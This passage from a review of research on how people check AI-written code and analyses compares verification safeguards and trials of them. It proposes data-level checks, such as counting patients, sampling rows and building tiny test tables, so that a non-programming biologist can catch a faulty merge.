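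By this rule, overconfidence could make people check more often. A novice who believes that d is 0.9 when it is 0.2 will think a half-hour check is worthwhile, do it, and find little. This fits the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which workers with more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking about AI output. Overconfidence would make people check less often if it led them to underestimate e, for instance because they felt sure they had asked the AI for the right thing.

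The rule shows why accountability, friction and better tools can have such different effects, even though people do not do this calculation and rarely know e or d. Accountability makes an error worse for the person responsible, so it encourages everyone to check, including those whose checks are useless. Making a check easier to perform lowers k and often raises d as well, since an easier check is usually also easier to interpret.

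### What each safeguard changes

Few of these trials measured checking and detection separately, so sorting the safeguards takes some judgment:

| Safeguard | Main effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Verify" prompt, order to verify, or second crew member | Check rate | No clear benefit |
| Explaining omission and commission errors | Check rate | A third fewer commission errors |
| Accountability | Check rate | Mixed |
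| Practice with a failing aid | Check rate, for the function that failed | Fewer errors of the kind practised |
| Delaying advice or answering first | Check rate | Helped with meals, and similar forcing failed on psychiatric risk |
| Asking about a plan's assumptions | Check rate and probably detection rate | Less overreliance |
| Warning when software finds a problem | Detection rate | Manipulative advice followed 18 points less often |
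| Explanations that are easy to verify | Cost of checking | Less overreliance |

Some safeguards could belong in more than one row. Practice with a failing aid may also help people take in more of what they open, which matters because some trained operators open every reading and still miss the contradiction. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, so it could raise their detection rate, though not for novices who cannot produce a decent answer themselves.

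The formula for undetected errors implies that added friction should help people most when they can recognise the errors, but none of these trials tested the same friction on both people who had learned to find the fault and people who had not. The meals and psychiatric experiments come closest, since one used a task that ordinary people can judge and the other a task that is hard for anyone. Forcing worked in one and failed in the other, but knowledge may not be the reason, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the kind of AI error and how the researchers measured it.

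## Trials of verification friction with AI-written code

Researchers have tested several kinds of friction on AI-written code, but almost always with people who could already program a little. Most of these trials measured what participants learned or how they felt about a tool, rather than how much wrong code they accepted. The trials therefore offer only indirect evidence about the biologist, who cannot read the merge script.

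### Explaining the code before using it

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested the Explanation Gate, a plugin that blocks AI-written code until the user has explained how it works. The 78 participants were students of computing and related subjects or recent graduates of short coding courses. All could write a simple function in JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React, the toolkit they had to use.

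Participants had 90 minutes to build a web page where students could enrol in courses. Sankaranarayanan divided them at random into three groups of 26. One group worked without AI, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the third used the same model with a gate. Whenever the AI inserted two or more lines at once, the gate opened a box with questions about how the code worked and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page.

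A second model, GPT-4o, scored the answer from 1 to 5. An answer that restated the code scored 1, one that picked out a single relevant feature scored 2, and one that explained how the parts worked together scored 3, the passing score. Anyone who scored lower received guiding questions and had to try again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average. Most rejected answers repeated the prompt or variable names without explaining what caused what.

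Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI for everyone and put the same bug into each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the page and vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the cause.

| | Without AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for working features | 65% | 92% | 89% |
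| Average time spent building | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Participants who repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups built about equally functional software, but 77% of the unrestricted users failed to repair the bug, compared with 39% of the gated users. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the groups were small, its true size could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

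The gate may have helped partly because its question resembled the test. The question was always about state updates, and the bug was a faulty state update. One of the sample answers used to calibrate the scoring explains the instruction that the bug removed. Gated users had therefore practised explaining the part that later broke, and might have gained less if the bug had been somewhere else. They also spent about twice as long writing, reading or explaining code (36 minutes compared with 18.5), and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed.

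The repair task measured how well participants later understood the code, not whether they accepted wrong code. Nobody planted errors in the code that participants had to approve. GPT-4o also scored the explanation rather than the code, so a good explanation of faulty code could pass. The biologist could pass by correctly explaining that the merge script keeps only patient numbers found in both tables, and 20 patients would still be missing from the merged data.

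### More effort, but no clear gain in learning

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven kinds of friction with showing students only the AI's code and an explanation. In one, students had to retype the code, and in another they had to put its scrambled lines in order. In the most promising, Lead-and-Reveal, students answered what the next step of the program should do and then saw the matching line of code.

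In the first experiment, 82 students in a data structures course studied AI solutions and then solved similar problems alone. Scores averaged 58 after Lead-and-Reveal and 32 after the plain display, but with only ten or eleven students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 42 students used a revised Lead-and-Reveal, one other technique and the plain display. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.8 times as long as the plain display, and scores averaged 55 after Lead-and-Reveal and 58 after the plain display.

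Kazemitabaar and colleagues emphasise another result, that Lead-and-Reveal brought students' confidence closer to their real ability. Confidence and ability had a correlation of 0.26 after Lead-and-Reveal (p = 0.017) and 0.16 after the plain display. This is weak evidence of better calibration, partly because the correlations differ only slightly. The p-value also fits 84 observations, which suggests the analysis counted each student's two test problems separately. With one observation per student, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.10.

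The researchers assumed that the AI's solutions were correct, apart from errors they inserted for one technique. The experiments therefore don't show whether friction stops people from accepting an AI's own mistakes.

### Showing the steps and assumptions

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) did count the mistakes people missed. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, they gave six tasks to 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. Each task contained two traps, and the AI had failed every task in ten trial runs with each tool. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it left out the company's sub-brands.

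Participants used each of three tools for two tasks. One was an ordinary chat. Another split the analysis into steps, each with a list of the AI's assumptions that the participant could edit. The third listed all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. The researchers told participants they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

Even so, in 31 of 108 cases participants declared a task finished while an error remained: 13 of 36 with the chat, 10 of 36 with the full list of assumptions and 8 of 36 with the steps. A fall from 36% with the chat to 22% with the steps would be useful, but it could easily be due to chance in a study this small. Participants rated checking as significantly easier with both new tools and felt more in control, although neither tool had a demonstrated effect on errors. In the experiment with meals, by contrast, people disliked the safeguards that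 worked best.

Participants mainly checked by reading the code, which the biologist cannot do. But the tools also displayed some information in ordinary language. One participant saw in a column summary that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown" and immediately corrected the AI's assumption about them. A similar summary of how often each patient number occurs would reveal the repeated blood tests.

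Virk and Liu tried a related idea on people who could not program. In their second survey, 18 marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in the same eight kinds of analysis as in the first, again without seeing the code. Each participant read four analyses laid out in numbered steps and four that also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different way to measure a model's errors.

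With numbered steps, detection rose substantially for only one flaw, the AI's failure to test more than one price in the range. Eight of nine participants noticed it, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. With both steps and alternatives, only four of nine noticed it. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout was not the only change.

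On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may encourage people to think harder in general. But some alternatives pointed directly to a shortcoming and still made little difference, and two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. An alternative is useful only if the reader can tell whether it is better, as the biologist probably could when choosing between keeping every patient and keeping only those whose numbers match.

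### Working researchers looking for errors

No published trial appears to have tested verification friction on working scientists who use AI-written code. The nearest equivalent is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), in which 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code behind them. Some of the studies contained errors the organisers already knew about, including faulty merges. The code came from the original researchers, not an AI.

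The organisers randomly divided participants into 103 teams, which had seven hours each. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, meaning errors that could affect a study's claims. Teams that could use ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74. Teams that had to let ChatGPT lead, and could not look at the article, the code or the data themselves, found 0.23.

The last group was in roughly the novice's position, because they could learn about the code only through the AI. But a rule kept them from reading the code, whereas novices lack the skill to understand it. They also used ChatGPT models from 2024, which were much weaker than current ones. More surprisingly, researchers who could both read the code and use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as those who read it without ChatGPT. The trial did not establish why. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code,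 or spent time writing prompts instead of looking for errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many minor errors they found.

### Which safeguards could help someone who cannot read code

A general reminder to check would do little to help the biologist. Skitka's "Verify" prompt made no clear difference even for students who could read every gauge, and the marketing professionals missed flaws despite a warning on every analysis. Marking suspicious code may not help either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which a tool highlighted parts of the code based on the probability the model had assigned to them, and programmers behaved no differently.

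A prompt could do more by naming a check that the biologist can do, such as counting the different patients in each table. Software could also count them and warn that 20 patients have no match. This warning would resemble the one that reduced manipulation by a chatbot. Neither idea has been tested in a trial with people who cannot read code.

Sankaranarayanan's Explanation Gate suits people who can already read some code. Someone who cannot might ask the AI for an explanation, paste it into the box, and pass without understanding it. A version for the biologist could instead ask about the data, such as what should happen to a patient with two blood tests. A similar question about unstated assumptions reduced overreliance in writing tasks, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on analysis code.

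A second reviewer could help even a complete novice by supplying the skill the novice lacks. The teams that worked without AI show that researchers can find serious errors in code they did not write, although it took them up to a day. However, scientists seldom report asking a colleague to check AI-written code.

An AI reviewer is easier to find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who compared AI and human reviews of papers in Nature-family journals credited several AI reviewers with finding discrepancies in the code. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured detection more directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. These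 errors were in papers rather than code, but the biologist's 20 lost patients are also an omission.

Adding AI reviewers gives less protection than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. More reviewers may also raise more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that AI-assisted checks have led scientists to repair their code. It also describes a project whose organisers had to withdraw a claim that a published result was wrong, because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

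The biologist cannot easily tell a good objection from a false alarm if both are about code. Asking the AI reviewer which patients an error affects would help, because the biologist can check a list of 20 missing patient numbers but not a complaint that the merge is fragile.

Planting errors could give people practice and show how well they check. In one technique that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, students had to find and fix three or four errors inserted into AI-written code. Six of the 11 students who used it called the errors confusing, and the group reported more frustration than students who were just shown the code. These students could already program. Errors in a script would be even less useful to the biologist, but a colleague could plant errors in a copy of the merged table, for instance by deleting some patients and duplicating others.

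The results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If someone catches a share p of the planted errors and also finds r real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = r / p

Suppose the biologist catches four of ten planted errors and two real ones. The estimated total is 2 / 0.4 = 5 real errors, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. It is also imprecise, because catching four of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 74%. Planting errors is still only a proposed safeguard for researchers who cannot read code.

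### Checks that do not require reading code

The biologist can find the faulty merge by examining the data. No trial appears to have tested the following checks on people who cannot read code, though experiments with programmers have tested some closely related ones.

Counting is the quickest check, but it matters what one counts:

| | Treatment table | Laboratory table | Merged table |
|---|---|---|---|
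| Rows | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| Different patient numbers | 200 | 200 | 180 |

The merged table and the treatment table both have 200 rows, so comparing only those two would reassure the biologist. The laboratory table has 220 rows because 20 patients had two tests, so comparing all three would leave the biologist with a question. The biologist can answer it by counting the different patients, which takes only copying the column of patient numbers into a spreadsheet and removing duplicates, without relying on the AI that wrote the merge.

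This example may help explain why studies disagree about whether people benefit from looking over a table. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, one study found that inspecting a table's size and contents was a successful check, while another found that it made people overconfident in incorrect results. In this example, counting the 180 patients would be a successful check, but glancing at the 200 rows would make people overconfident.

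Tools could make such checks easier. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes an experiment with a tool that shows programmers the values inside a program as it runs. According to *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), the experiment showed that displaying these values continuously makes AI-written code easier to validate. A similar tool could show the biologist the number of patients after every step, but this is still only a proposal.

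Counts can be right when the data are wrong. If the script attached each blood result to the wrong patient, the merged table could still contain 200 different patients. To catch this, the biologist can look up some patients in the original tables. If an error affects a share f of patients, the chance that n randomly chosen patients include at least one affected patient is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

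Barring coincidence, an error that affects every patient will show up at the first lookup. For the 20 lost patients, f is 0.1, so ten lookups have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 29 have about a 95% chance. The biologist must choose the patients from the original treatment table because the merged table doesn't contain the lost ones.

Another check is to run the script on tiny tables for which the biologist has worked out the answer by hand:

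| Invented patient | Blood tests in the tiny laboratory table | Correct result | Result of the faulty script |
|---|---|---|---|
| P001 | One | One row | One row |
| P002 | Two | One row | Two rows |
| P003 | One, under the number P-003 | One row | No row |

The total is three rows in both cases, so the biologist has to compare the patients and not just the total. To write down the correct result first, the biologist also has to decide which of P002's two tests to use, which the original request didn't specify.

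The main weakness of the tiny tables is that they expose only the problems their author thought to include. Someone who does not know that the laboratory typed some patient numbers differently would probably not think to include P-003. It is therefore safer to sort the real numbers, look for odd ones, and copy some of those rows into the test.

Experiments with programmers give this check some indirect support. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a tool that shows programmers test cases for AI-written code and asks them to judge whether each is right or to supply the correct output. Participants could generally do this, although the researchers caution that specifying the output may be harder in practice. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the assertions stated general rules, and programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect ones. A concrete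 patient may be easier to judge than a rule, but the two experiments used different tasks.

The biologist could also compare the merged table with one from an independently written version of the script. Where the tables differ, the biologist can look up the affected patients without knowing which script is right. Some differences will be legitimate, for instance if one version keeps a patient's first blood test and the other averages both. This is a proposal for people who cannot read code, and few researchers do anything like it. Only two of the 506 accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* mention cross-checking with another AI.

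The value of comparing two versions depends on how independent the second is. If s is the chance that the second version repeats a mistake in the first, the comparison exposes a fraction 1 − s of the first version's mistakes. If one script in ten is wrong and s is 0.5, undetected errors fall from 10% to 5% of scripts. Two AI models given the same request, with no mention of the mistyped numbers, could easily produce the same faulty merge, which would make s close to 1. Matching the patients in a spreadsheet, or asking a colleague who knows the laboratory's records, would probably give a more independent answer.

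AI-written tests have the same weakness. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents repeated a mistake from their own code in the tests they wrote for it. An AI that assumes one blood test per patient might check that the merged table has 200 rows, and the faulty merge would pass. The biologist should therefore choose what to count and work out the right answers for the tiny tables without the AI's help.

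Some analyses cannot be checked this way. If an AI chooses the wrong filter for smoothing brain-scan data, the number of patients will still be correct, and a novice may not know what the smoothed signal should look like. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers and found that they decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result. A researcher who cannot read code could follow the same rule by letting an AI write the merge but asking a colleague who understands signal processing to choose the filter.
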